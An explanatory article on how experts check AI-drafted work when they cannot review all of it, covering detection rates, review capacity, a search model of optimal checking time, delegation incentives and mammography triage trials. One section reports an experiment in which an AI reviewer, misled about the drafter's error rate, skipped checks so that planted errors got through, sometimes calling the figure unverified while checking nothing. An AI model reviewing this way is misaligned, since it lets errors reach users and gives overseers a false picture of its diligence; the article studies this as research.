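# How experts verify AI-drafted work when they cannot check all of it

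## What does it mean to verify a machine's draft, and why can experts not check everything?

A *draft* is any output that a machine produces for a person to accept, correct or reject, whether it is a paragraph or ten thousand lines of code. Verifying a draft means finding out whether it is right before anyone uses it. Editors have long checked reporters' work, and programmers have long checked each other's. But language models, and the agents built on them (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), now write software, proofs, replies to patients and consulting reports in minutes, while the specialists who must approve this work read no faster than before.

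### The workflow

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines an analyst who needs a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings. By hand the job takes ninety minutes. With a machine it goes like this:

1. The analyst specifies the task: which companies, which quarter, which figures.
2. The machine drafts the brief.
3. The analyst checks the draft.
4. The analyst corrects it, sends it back with new instructions, or throws it away.
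5. Somebody puts a name to the result and answers for it if it turns out to be wrong.

People can skip step 3 without anyone noticing, at least for a while. Lijo compares an analyst with a colleague. The analyst reads the draft against the filings, finds and fixes two wrong figures, and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The colleague reads only the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Skipping the check saves twenty-eight minutes, but the brief goes out with both figures wrong.

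Scientists have begun to work in the same way. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, describe researchers who give directions in plain language while agents search the literature, write the code, analyse the data and draft the paper. The work follows a cycle of instructing, executing, presenting, evaluating and redirecting, which a researcher may repeat many times before releasing anything. The researcher's name still goes on the paper, and Feng and Liu expect that person to be able to defend every conclusion in it.

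The analyst who took thirty-four minutes was *inspecting* the draft, comparing it line by line with the sources. An expert can also *redo* the work from scratch and compare the answers, or *run a test* that shows whether the draft works. For example, a programmer can run new code on inputs with known answers, and a mathematician can have a proof assistant such as Lean check every step of a proof written in its formal language.

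Redoing the work is a thorough check, but it takes the full ninety minutes, so the machine saves no time. If the two answers differ, the expert still has to work out which one is wrong. David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), also doubted this approach because it uses the person as a second copy of the machine. He asked whether a pair whose members contribute different things would be more reliable.

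Tests are easy to repeat, but a test covers only what somebody thought to put into it, and code can pass every test while solving the wrong problem. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of the 322 who answered questions about how AI-assisted coding had changed their reviewing, 56% said they now put more effort into making sure a proposed change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Checking this still requires a person who reads the draft and knows what it is for.

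### Two mistakes and the basic rates

Reviewers go wrong in two directions. An *escaped error* is an error that passes review and reaches whoever uses the work. A *false rejection* is a correct draft that the reviewer judges to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer goes through 100 drafts, with these invented results:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong | 3 (escaped errors) | 7 | 10 |
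| Draft is right | 81 | 9 (false rejections) | 90 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The *error rate* is the share of the machine's drafts that contain an error that matters, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer recognises as wrong, here 7 in 10, or 70%. People who quote one figure for "accuracy" tend to confuse the machine's error rate with the reviewer's detection rate.

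More than half of her rejections (9 of 16) were mistakes, although she misjudged only one correct draft in ten. That share rises as the machine improves. If the machine's error rate falls to 1% and she judges drafts as accurately as before, she will correctly reject 7 of 1,000 drafts and wrongly reject 99. A person in that position might stop trusting her own suspicions.

A high detection rate also means little by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell wrong drafts from right ones (sensitivity) and how much evidence they require before rejecting one (the criterion). Woods proposed applying the theory to people who filter machine output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to overseers who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs in *Effective Human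 Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

Where to set the criterion depends on which mistake does more harm. In a clinic, a wrong dose that reaches a patient is usually worse than a good reply that a doctor needlessly rewrites. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) covers the opposite case, the search for solutions to open research problems, where machines produce many candidates and few are valid. Its automated filter rejects as many invalid candidates as it can while capping the share of valid ones it rejects. Rejecting a valid candidate is the worse mistake here because it may be the only one, whereas an invalid candidate that gets through wastes some of an expert's time.

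### The arithmetic of capacity

All of these rates apply only to drafts that somebody looked at. *Review capacity* is the number of drafts that the available experts can check properly in a given time. An expert who spends 12 minutes on each draft can check 40 in an eight-hour day. If the machine produces 400 drafts a day, 360 of them, or 90%, go unchecked. Checking all 400 would take ten experts, or one expert spending 72 seconds on each.

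At the rates in the table, with 10% of drafts containing errors, 40 of that day's 400 drafts are wrong. A reviewer who checks 40 drafts at random will see about 4 of the wrong ones and catch about 3, so about 37 go undetected. Even if she caught every error she saw, about 36 would go undetected. At this volume, improving the reviewer would barely help, but choosing which drafts she sees by a method better than random selection could help a great deal.

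*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) states the general condition that the effort needed to check one item, multiplied by the number of items, must not exceed what the community can supply. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes the consequence for journals. If each researcher produces *k* times as many manuscripts and the reviewers' time stays fixed, the time available for each manuscript falls roughly as 1/*k*. In some places *k* is already large. Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (September 2026) that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human research.

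Forty checks a day is also a high estimate, because experts have other work. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At 12 minutes a check, that is 30 to 50 checks a week.

Scientific publishing shows the same problem over a longer period, with demand for reviewing climbing while the supply has roughly stood still. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites publishers' reports that submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and that Springer Nature's rose by more than 30%. On one major submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the years for which the system has data, so the number of acceptances probably held level or grew a little. AI did not start this trend. Achim also cites a study of six ecology and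 evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) that AI agents had submitted to popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, though someone may have looked at the code without leaving a record. In the projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the people's. These data therefore do not show that reviewers neglect machines' code in particular.

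### Why checking is slow

Feng and Liu argue that reviewers cannot check the most useful drafts in a minute. Reading a 200-line script properly, they say, takes more concentrated effort than writing it, because a reader has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging whether it is correct, while the author gains that understanding by writing the script.

They also argue that the gap should last. Once a plan exists, the work of generating a draft grows roughly with its length, and the machine does most of it. The reviewer's work grows with both the draft's length and the depth of its reasoning. She has to form her own picture of what the draft should be doing, check each step against it, and decide whether any departure is a harmless variant or a real error. If she skips a level of the reasoning, she can miss a mistake that everything later depends on. Expertise doesn't let her skip this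 work, since judging whether a statistical test suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the test.

Feng and Liu's argument that checking takes as much time as doing the work is plausible, but they offer no measurements of review time, and existing measurements suggest that checking is faster. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, found that experts reported needing 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves, while graders took 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to assess a model's version. Grading is only a stand-in for review, and someone who has to sign the result might well read more slowly than a grader. Still, 27% is far from equal, and the argument seems safest for long chains of reasoning.

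Review is a bottleneck even when the model is not as good as the expert, though. GPT-5, the strongest model in that analysis but since overtaken by newer ones, finished a draft in about four and a half minutes. An expert needed 109 minutes to review it, some 24 times as long. *GDPval* also estimates the time saved. Drafting alone was 90 times faster than the expert, who took 404 minutes to do the work. Adding the review, and a complete redo of the 61% of drafts that did not beat the expert's own work, brings the total to roughly 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. The redo assumption is harsh, because many drafts need only a small repair. But even if the model always got it right, reviewing every draft would limit the speedup to 3.7 times (404 divided by 109).

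People who do this work describe a heavier load than those averages suggest. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, May 2026) reports what practitioners said around an industry panel that the two held for business students in New Zealand. Nobody timed the work, but the practitioners said that someone skilled with AI tools can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even outside their own field, and that a subject expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. By their account, the reviewer's share of the total work on a document has risen from about 20% to more than 80%, and the person who creates it does the rest.

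Those shares don't necessarily mean that reviewers spend more time on each report. Suppose a report used to take forty hours to write and ten to polish, and now takes half an hour to generate and four hours to fix. The reviewer's share of the time has risen from 20% to nearly 90%, yet she spends less time on that report than before. She is overwhelmed by the number of reports, and Tate and Yang attribute the problem to speed and volume. Their reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they cannot keep up.

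Reviewers now do some of the checking that authors used to do themselves. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) treats whatever an author leaves unchecked as a debt that passes to reviewers, who cannot realistically reconstruct every analysis or recover every source. The developers whom Newman and colleagues studied similarly complained about coworkers who submit AI-written code without first taking proper responsibility for it. The measured effect on each review conversation is modest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 such conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

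### Who answers for the result

Woods wrote about the expert systems of the 1980s, which took in the facts of a case and returned a diagnosis or a plan. He noticed that the machine solved the problem, while the human fed it data, filtered out its bad answers and remained responsible for the outcome. When people hand a problem to a human specialist, they normally hand over authority and responsibility together, but with these systems only the authority shifted to the machine.

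Woods doubted that the user's authority to overrule the program meant much when the only practical choices were to accept or reject its answer. He foresaw a double bind in which some users would reject everything, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable, while others would accept everything because overruling it and being wrong was too risky. He quoted a description of circuit designers whose layout program did the whole job except for five wires. The engineer who was supposed to finish it had no idea why the program had put things where it had, and needed to rethink the entire problem from the beginning.

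Besides accepting or rejecting a draft, today's user can question the language model, ask for its sources or send the draft back. But those options take time, and a reviewer with 72 seconds for each draft can only accept or reject it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the opportunity, the capability and the resources to override a system among the conditions for real control. An organisation can give a reviewer formal authority but too little time to use it. She is still accountable. Tate and Yang point out that the law treats AI tools as property, which cannot owe anyone a duty, so final accountability falls on people.

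An organisation whose experts can check perhaps a tenth of the work has to decide how to divide it. It also has to ask whether an expert who cannot verify the machine's work adds anything. Woods thought a person and a machine together should do better than either alone, but he warned that a badly designed pairing could do worse than the machine by itself.

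## How much checking is worth the expert's time?

An expert with 400 drafts and time for 40 has to decide which ones to open and when to stop reading each one. This section starts with when to stop, because a draft is only worth opening if checking it saves more than her time is worth. Lijo works out this trade-off with a model from search theory, which Bernard Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946. In Lijo's version, the hidden object is the error in the draft.

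### The search model

Suppose a draft contains one error that matters, and the reviewer reads steadily with no idea where it is. Her chance of having found it after V minutes is

detection rate = 1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes her to find an error that is there. If k is 5 minutes, she has a 63% chance of finding it in the first five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each extra five minutes finds 63% of whatever she would still have missed, so the returns shrink.

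Now let q be the machine's error rate. An error she finds costs R minutes to repair. An error she misses costs c minutes later on, often for somebody else. The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is

V + q × [detection rate × R + (1 − detection rate) × c]

At the start of the check she finds errors at a rate of q/k per minute, and each find saves c − R minutes. Starting to read therefore pays only if q(c − R)/k is greater than 1, which means the error rate must exceed

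q* = k/(c − R)

Above q*, she should keep reading until another minute saves only a minute. The saving starts at q/q* minutes per minute and shrinks in proportion to exp(−V/k), so it reaches 1 when

V = k ln(q/q*)

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, for an error that takes ten hours to undo, so q* is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the machine gets 10% of its drafts wrong, the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes. Without any check, undoing errors would take an average of 60 minutes per draft. With the 12-minute check, the average total for checking, repairs and undoing missed errors is about 18 minutes per draft.

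The same formulas give the following for other error rates:

| Machine's error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts that go out wrong | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.50% | 3.0 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 min |

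On these figures, each 12-minute check saves about 42 minutes net, so an organisation with more of these drafts than its experts can check should hire more experts if it can find them.

The model simplifies review by assuming that each draft has at most one error, every repair works, and the reviewer never rejects a correct draft. It also assumes that she decides in advance to read for V minutes and uses all of them. The most important number, c, is the one organisations are least likely to have measured, and Lijo does not measure it either.

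### How many clean drafts justify stopping?

A reviewer should stop checking once the machine's error rate is below q*, but she can only learn the error rate by checking. If the rate were exactly at that threshold, 0.85%, the chance that n drafts in a row would have no errors is 0.9915^n, which is about 5% at n = 352. So 352 audited drafts without an error are enough for her to say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is low enough to stop.

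As a rule of thumb, she needs 3/q* clean drafts. The number grows with the stakes, so if she lost 6,000 minutes to an escaped error instead of 600, she would need about 3,600. In the original example, finding one error during the audits raises the requirement from 352 drafts to roughly 560.

At 12 minutes each, 352 audits take 70 hours. They would actually need longer, because a 12-minute check misses 8% of errors and an audit has to find nearly all of them. The result also applies only to the kind of task the expert audited. A good score on a public benchmark can't replace the audits, since nobody knows how the error rate on the benchmark compares with the error rate on, say, this firm's quarterly briefs.

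### Why a better machine makes the work faster but not cleaner

Surprisingly, when the machine's error rate falls from 30% to 2%, 0.85% of the finished drafts are still wrong (fourth column of the table).

The reviewer stops checking when the chance of a remaining error has dropped to a threshold, q*, which depends on how hard errors are to find and how much harm they do, but not on the machine's error rate. With a more accurate machine, she starts closer to q* and reaches it sooner. This saves her time, but the finished work is just as likely to contain an error until the machine's error rate falls below q* and she stops checking altogether.

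The time she saves depends on the ratio of the old error rate to the new one. Cutting the rate from 30% to 20% saves 2 minutes a draft, while cutting it from 10% to 1% saves 11.5. If errors were harmful enough to push q* below 0.1%, going from 1% to 0.1% would save another 11.5 minutes, although the machine's accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point.

An organisation can reduce the number of errors that escape by making errors easier to find. Halving k from 5 minutes to 2.5 halves q*, so half as many errors escape. At a 10% error rate, it also cuts the best checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. When the error rate is only just above q*, however, easier checking lengthens the check, because reading has become more worthwhile. Making the reviewer take escaped errors more seriously also reduces their number, but it makes the check longer.

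### The price of over-trust

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose it is 10% and she believes it is 1%. She will read for 50 seconds, as the table recommends for 1%, and catch 15% of the errors. As a result, 8.5% of drafts will go out wrong, when she expects only 0.85%.

On the clock she looks excellent, having saved about 12 minutes a draft in checking and repairs. Once somebody has dealt with the extra errors, each draft has cost 33.5 minutes more than it needed to. In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still checks a little, lets through m times as many errors and loses

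k(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft. If the true error rate lies between q* and m times q*, she doesn't check at all and the loss is smaller.

A reviewer who overestimates the machine's error rate tenfold wastes 7 minutes a draft on needless reading, about a fifth of the loss from trusting the machine too much. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate therefore does better to guess high.

Over-trust is hard to spot from time sheets because experts who check too little finish sooner and look more productive. Lijo suggests over-trust as one possible explanation for an experiment in which consultants given a language model worked faster but were wrong more often. Lijo also concedes that people who knew the model's error rate but had little at stake would have behaved the same way.

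### What changes with the detection curve

The formulas assume an exponential curve, and nobody has shown that expert review follows one. Lijo tried two other curves. In the first, the reviewer finds obvious errors quickly and then slows down sharply. In the second, she starts slowly and speeds up as she comes to understand the draft. With either curve, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of errors that escape review changes as the machine improves.

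The slow-starting curve seems more realistic than the exponential one for long chains of reasoning, if Feng and Liu are right that a reader has to reconstruct the author's logic before she can judge it. On that curve, hurried checks are nearly useless. An expert who spent 72 seconds on each of 400 drafts would catch 21% of the errors under the exponential curve, but about 6% under the slow-starting one.

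The result also changes if she stops at the first error she finds, as many reviewers would. The output then gets very slightly worse as the machine improves, with the share of bad drafts that get past her rising from 0.60% when the machine's error rate is 30% to 0.84% when it is 2%.

The finding about over-trust depends less on which curve is used. Under any curve, a person who believes errors are rarer never checks more, so she never takes longer or lets fewer errors through. In 11 of Lijo's 12 simulated comparisons using the other two curves, over-trust made checking faster and let more errors through. In the remaining one, it made no difference.

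Errors that no amount of reading will reveal are a more serious problem. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) allow for such errors in *Queue & AI*, which derived much the same checking rule five months before Lijo. Suppose that half of the machine's errors are invisible to this reviewer. Reading is then worth less, so her threshold doubles to 1.7%, and at a 10% error rate she should read for 9 minutes instead of 12. About 5.8% of the drafts go out wrong, and 5 points of that are errors she could never have caught. Halving the machine's error rate lowers the share going out wrong to about 3.3%, so in this case a better machine does give cleaner work. "Faster but not cleaner" therefore describes a reviewer who could find any error given enough time, not an expert whose machine works beyond her understanding.

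Bartolucci and Vivo also account for the queue. While a reviewer reads one draft the others wait, so on a busy day each minute she spends reviewing should count as more than a minute. If it counts as five, the threshold in Lijo's example rises from 0.85% to 4.2%, and a draft with a 10% risk of error gets 4 minutes instead of 12. In one of their own numerical examples, riskier drafts become more common and take longer to review, so the queue grows, and the level of risk below which the reviewer accepts a draft unchecked rises from 11% to 33%. Given the backlog, she is right to check less even though the drafts are worse. More reviewers or fewer drafts would fix this, since telling her to be more careful would only lengthen the queue.

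Errors that reviewers miss can delay other work in the same queue when they come back for repair. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks that take an hour by hand with AI drafts that take half an hour to review, where 15% of the drafts later return and need well over two hours each. Including repairs, the average task takes 51 minutes with AI drafts instead of 60. But tasks wait longer than before if the team would have been busy less than about 76% of the time working by hand, because each returning draft holds up everything behind it.

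### When somebody else pays for the error

Lijo's reviewer counts all 600 minutes of an escaped error, whoever spends them. A real reviewer might count only the minutes she expects to spend herself. If that is 60 minutes, her personal q* is 5/50, or 10%. She will then send out drafts from a machine with a 10% error rate without reading them, which is sensible from her own point of view.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a model around that conflict. Their worker makes two choices: whether to do a task herself or give it to the machine, and how hard to check what comes back. If she finds an error, she redoes the task from scratch. Call her own success rate p_w, the machine's p_a, the share of tasks she delegates d, and her detection rate φ. The overall success rate is

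(1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

The three terms are the tasks she does herself and gets right, the tasks the machine gets right, and the machine's failures that she catches and redoes correctly.

In the main example, the expert succeeds 75% of the time and the machine 65%. If she delegates everything, she has to catch 38% of the machine's errors to get back to 75%. If she caught all of them, she would reach 91%.

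The expert chooses what suits her best, given her stake in success and the effort of working and checking. Her employer has more at stake and bears only part of her effort. Huang and colleagues prove that she always chooses one of three regimes: *manual work*, *unverified delegation* (they call it pure delegation) or *verified delegation*. Her choice depends on how quickly she works and how good she is at finding errors.

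Take three workers from this example who are equally fast and differ only in that last skill, which the model scores from 0 to 1. All three delegate. Their gains and losses, compared with doing the task by hand, are in the model's arbitrary units:

| Skill at finding errors | Errors caught | Success rate | Worker's gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% (no checking) | 65% | +1.1 | −1.85 |
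| 0.3 | 23% | 71% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 76% | +1.6 | +0.6 |

Delegating saves the first worker 2.5 units of effort but lowers her chance of success by ten percentage points. The gap between success and failure is worth 14 units to her, so she loses 1.4 and comes out 1.1 ahead. The gap is worth 26 units to the employer, who therefore loses 2.6 and gains only 0.75 from her saved effort. The employer ends up 1.85 behind, even though she hasn't misjudged the machine or been careless. The second worker checks only as much as is worthwhile for her, which is too little for the employer.

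**Why behaviour jumps.** In this model, each delegated task brings the worker the same gain or loss, so she should delegate every task if it is a gain and none if it is a loss. A worker who is poor at finding errors, and for whom a task takes 1.39 units of effort, does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the effort rises to 1.41, she gives everything to the machine, unchecked, and success drops to 65%. A manager watching the results might look for a sudden cause of the drop, even though the effort rose only slightly.

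These jumps lead to two odd results. First, a better machine can lower the quality of some workers' output. If the machine's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, some fast workers who used to do the job themselves at 75% will hand it over unchecked. (They will also switch if they merely *believe* the machine has reached 70%, and then their success rate falls to 65%.) Second, getting better at finding errors can lower quality. A fast worker who becomes just good enough at checking to find delegation worthwhile may still miss so many errors that her success rate falls from 75% to about 74%.

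Huang and colleagues show that the jumps become less abrupt if delegating becomes more trouble the more a worker does it, or if tasks vary in difficulty. Real work has both features, so gradual change seems more likely than sudden change. The conflict of interest remains with these features included, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the detection curve. A tight time limit makes it worse, because a worker who has no time to do the task by hand and little skill at checking can only delegate without verifying. An employer who can observe checking could pay for it directly, and in the model this moves some workers from unverified to verified delegation.

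### One clinician's X-rays

To show how someone might estimate the model's quantities from real records, Huang and colleagues use one clinician's readings from a public collection of chest X-rays. A reading counts as a success only if it agrees with the expert panel on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded on 44.7% of the cases, the AI alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output on 39.5%. Putting these rates into the success formula gives a detection rate of about 9%.

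There were only 38 cases, so the three figures represent 17, 14 and 15 correct readings, and the estimated detection rate depends on a single extra case. Huang and colleagues also excluded the cases in which the AI was right and the clinician wrong, because their model doesn't allow for a person overriding a correct draft. Excluding them makes the clinician look better. The recorded time per case was longer with the AI than without it, and became shorter only after they subtracted an allowance for entering the answers.

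The result is also somewhat inconsistent. Huang and colleagues estimate the clinician's skill by assuming that the clinician delegates fully and does the optimal amount of checking, but the fitted model then implies that this clinician should not delegate at all. They present the exercise as a way of mapping data onto the model, and it doesn't test whether clinicians behave as the model assumes.

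### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo ran a test with an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer instead of a human expert. It checked briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong quarter or from another company. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered a whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours (600 minutes). A full check took 27 minutes, so it was better than no check whenever more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

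Lijo first fixed the number of lookups to see how many errors the reviewer would catch at each level. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The returns shrink, as the search model requires, but the exponential curve fitted only a little better than a straight line, and there were just 25 faulty drafts at each level.

He then told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose. On average it checked more as the rate went up, roughly in line with the logarithm. But the average hid what was going on. In 96% of the reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines:

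- At an error rate of 2%, three reviews in four checked nothing.
- At 5%, where the two options cost nearly the same, 54% checked every line.
- From 10% upwards, every review checked every line.

So the reviewer compared a full check with no check and chose the one that would lose less time overall. It overlooked the partial checks that the search model recommends, even though a single lookup caught a third of the errors. The loss from this was small, at most about four minutes a draft at the error rates for which Lijo calculated it. The experiment also could not show errors escaping at a constant rate, because nine lookups complete the search and leave no errors to find.

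In the over-trust test, which gave a clearer result, Lijo told the reviewer that 40 drafts had an error rate of 3%, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Using the stated time values, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of trouble.

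The reviewing model corrected the wrong figure whenever it opened a line that exposed it, so every error that got through was one it hadn't checked. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, and errors still got through in 17.5% of the briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing.

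Checking was a waste for another model in the experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, which made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. At these prices, about 67 clean audits are enough to justify stopping, so the organisation could have dropped the review. The review caught nothing and made the work 2.2 times as expensive as having Sonnet write the brief alone.

These results are good evidence about one model that was given the costs in its instructions and worked on one kind of task with planted errors. They don't directly show how people would behave, because people are seldom told the costs, and they get tired, get bored and have other things to do.

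### Do people weigh these costs?

To some extent, people check AI output more carefully when more is at stake and when checking is easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI when a correct result earned them a bonus, and more when the explanation they had to check was hard to follow. How often people expect the AI to be wrong also seems to matter. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking task put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

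The same fact-checkers also gave the AI's predictions too little weight in their decisions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. It is hard to explain both results by a single level of trust in the AI. A person can stop looking too soon and still be too reluctant to change her mind, and the search model covers only the first problem.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, people who use AI agents described something close to the model's trade-off. They said they checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. They also mentioned their interest in the task, which no formula here includes. Some had started checking less without deciding to, and one noticed only when the AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it".

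## How do teams divide the work when only some outputs can be checked?

An expert who has time to check 40 of the day's 400 drafts catches only about 3 of the 40 wrong ones if she picks at random. If a program scores each draft for risk, and half of the wrong drafts land in the riskiest tenth, she can check that tenth in the same time. She then sees 20 wrong drafts and catches 14, although she is no better at finding errors.

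Teams use *triage*, giving more expert attention to outputs that look riskier. They also use *deferral*, where the machine hands experts the cases it is likely to get wrong, and *random audits*, where experts check a random sample. Another option is to give the machine only work that is easy to check. Each rule requires a team to know something in advance. The best evidence on how well the rules work comes from breast cancer screening.

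### Triage by risk score

A team that uses triage needs a score that separates wrong outputs from right ones and a cut-off below which it will check less. To set the cut-off sensibly, the team has to know how many errors fall on each side, so someone must already have determined the correct answer for many past cases. Screening programmes can do this because many of the cancers they miss turn up later in a cancer registry.

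European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and almost all of the scans are normal. Researchers in southwest Sweden tested whether one reader would do for most of them in a randomised trial called MASAI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Half of the women got the usual two readers without AI. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10:

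- One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read scans that scored 10.
- Scans in the top 1% of risk carried an extra flag, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for more tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

Sixteen radiologists took part. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read. They could see the AI's score from the start, but they were supposed to finish reading a scan before turning on the marks showing where the AI had found something suspicious.

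The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Together the two papers give these results for 105,915 women:

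| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

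Reading work fell by 44%, with almost no change in false alarms. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would be good enough if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% is just below that. A 12% difference could easily be chance, so the trial can't establish the claim in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press text published by ecancer, that AI reduced interval cancer diagnoses by that amount.

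The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret than it looks. Counting both screening and the interval afterwards, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although two large random groups should contain about the same number. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Chance may explain some of the remaining 65, but the rest were presumably cancers that would have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some of those women will have benefited from early treatment, and others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues give some grounds for optimism, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the number of lowest-grade early cancers did not increase.

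A human read every scan in the MASAI trial. The AI decided whether a scan got one reader or two, and the readers often disagreed with it, recalling only 39% of the women whose scans carried the extra flag. The AI also pointed readers to suspicious spots, so nobody can tell from this trial how much of the benefit came from triage alone.

A Danish programme has worked in a similar way since November 2021. Its AI sends about 70% of scans to a single reader, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

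### Scans that no radiologist reads

Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested a bolder rule in Córdoba, Spain, with the same AI system. Under their AI strategy, a scan that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without any radiologist looking at it, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Two other radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, so no woman depended on the AI alone, and the researchers could compare both strategies on the same 31,301 women.

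OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening* reports that the AI strategy left 19,917 scans unread and cut the number of readings by 64%, from 62,602 to 22,768. The strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the usual method.

Of the 252 cancers that either strategy found, 11 were in scans that the AI strategy left unread. That is about one for every 1,800 unread scans, compared with one for every 47 scans that radiologists read. The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that the usual readers found, so the other 13, slightly more than half, were in scans that two radiologists had read with the AI's help.

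The AI strategy found 30 more cancers but recalled roughly 220 more women. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The researchers had set a limit of 5%, so the AI strategy failed this part of the test. The trial also could not measure how many interval cancers would have occurred under the AI strategy alone, because women whose cancers were spotted only by the usual readers still got their diagnoses.

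Other studies suggest that radiologists could leave a large share of scans unread. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that designs of this kind removed 20% to 70% of mammograms from radiologists' work. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the average share at 42%, with AI systems catching 97.8% of abnormal scans. But this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial in which low-risk scans actually go unread and researchers follow the women for years.

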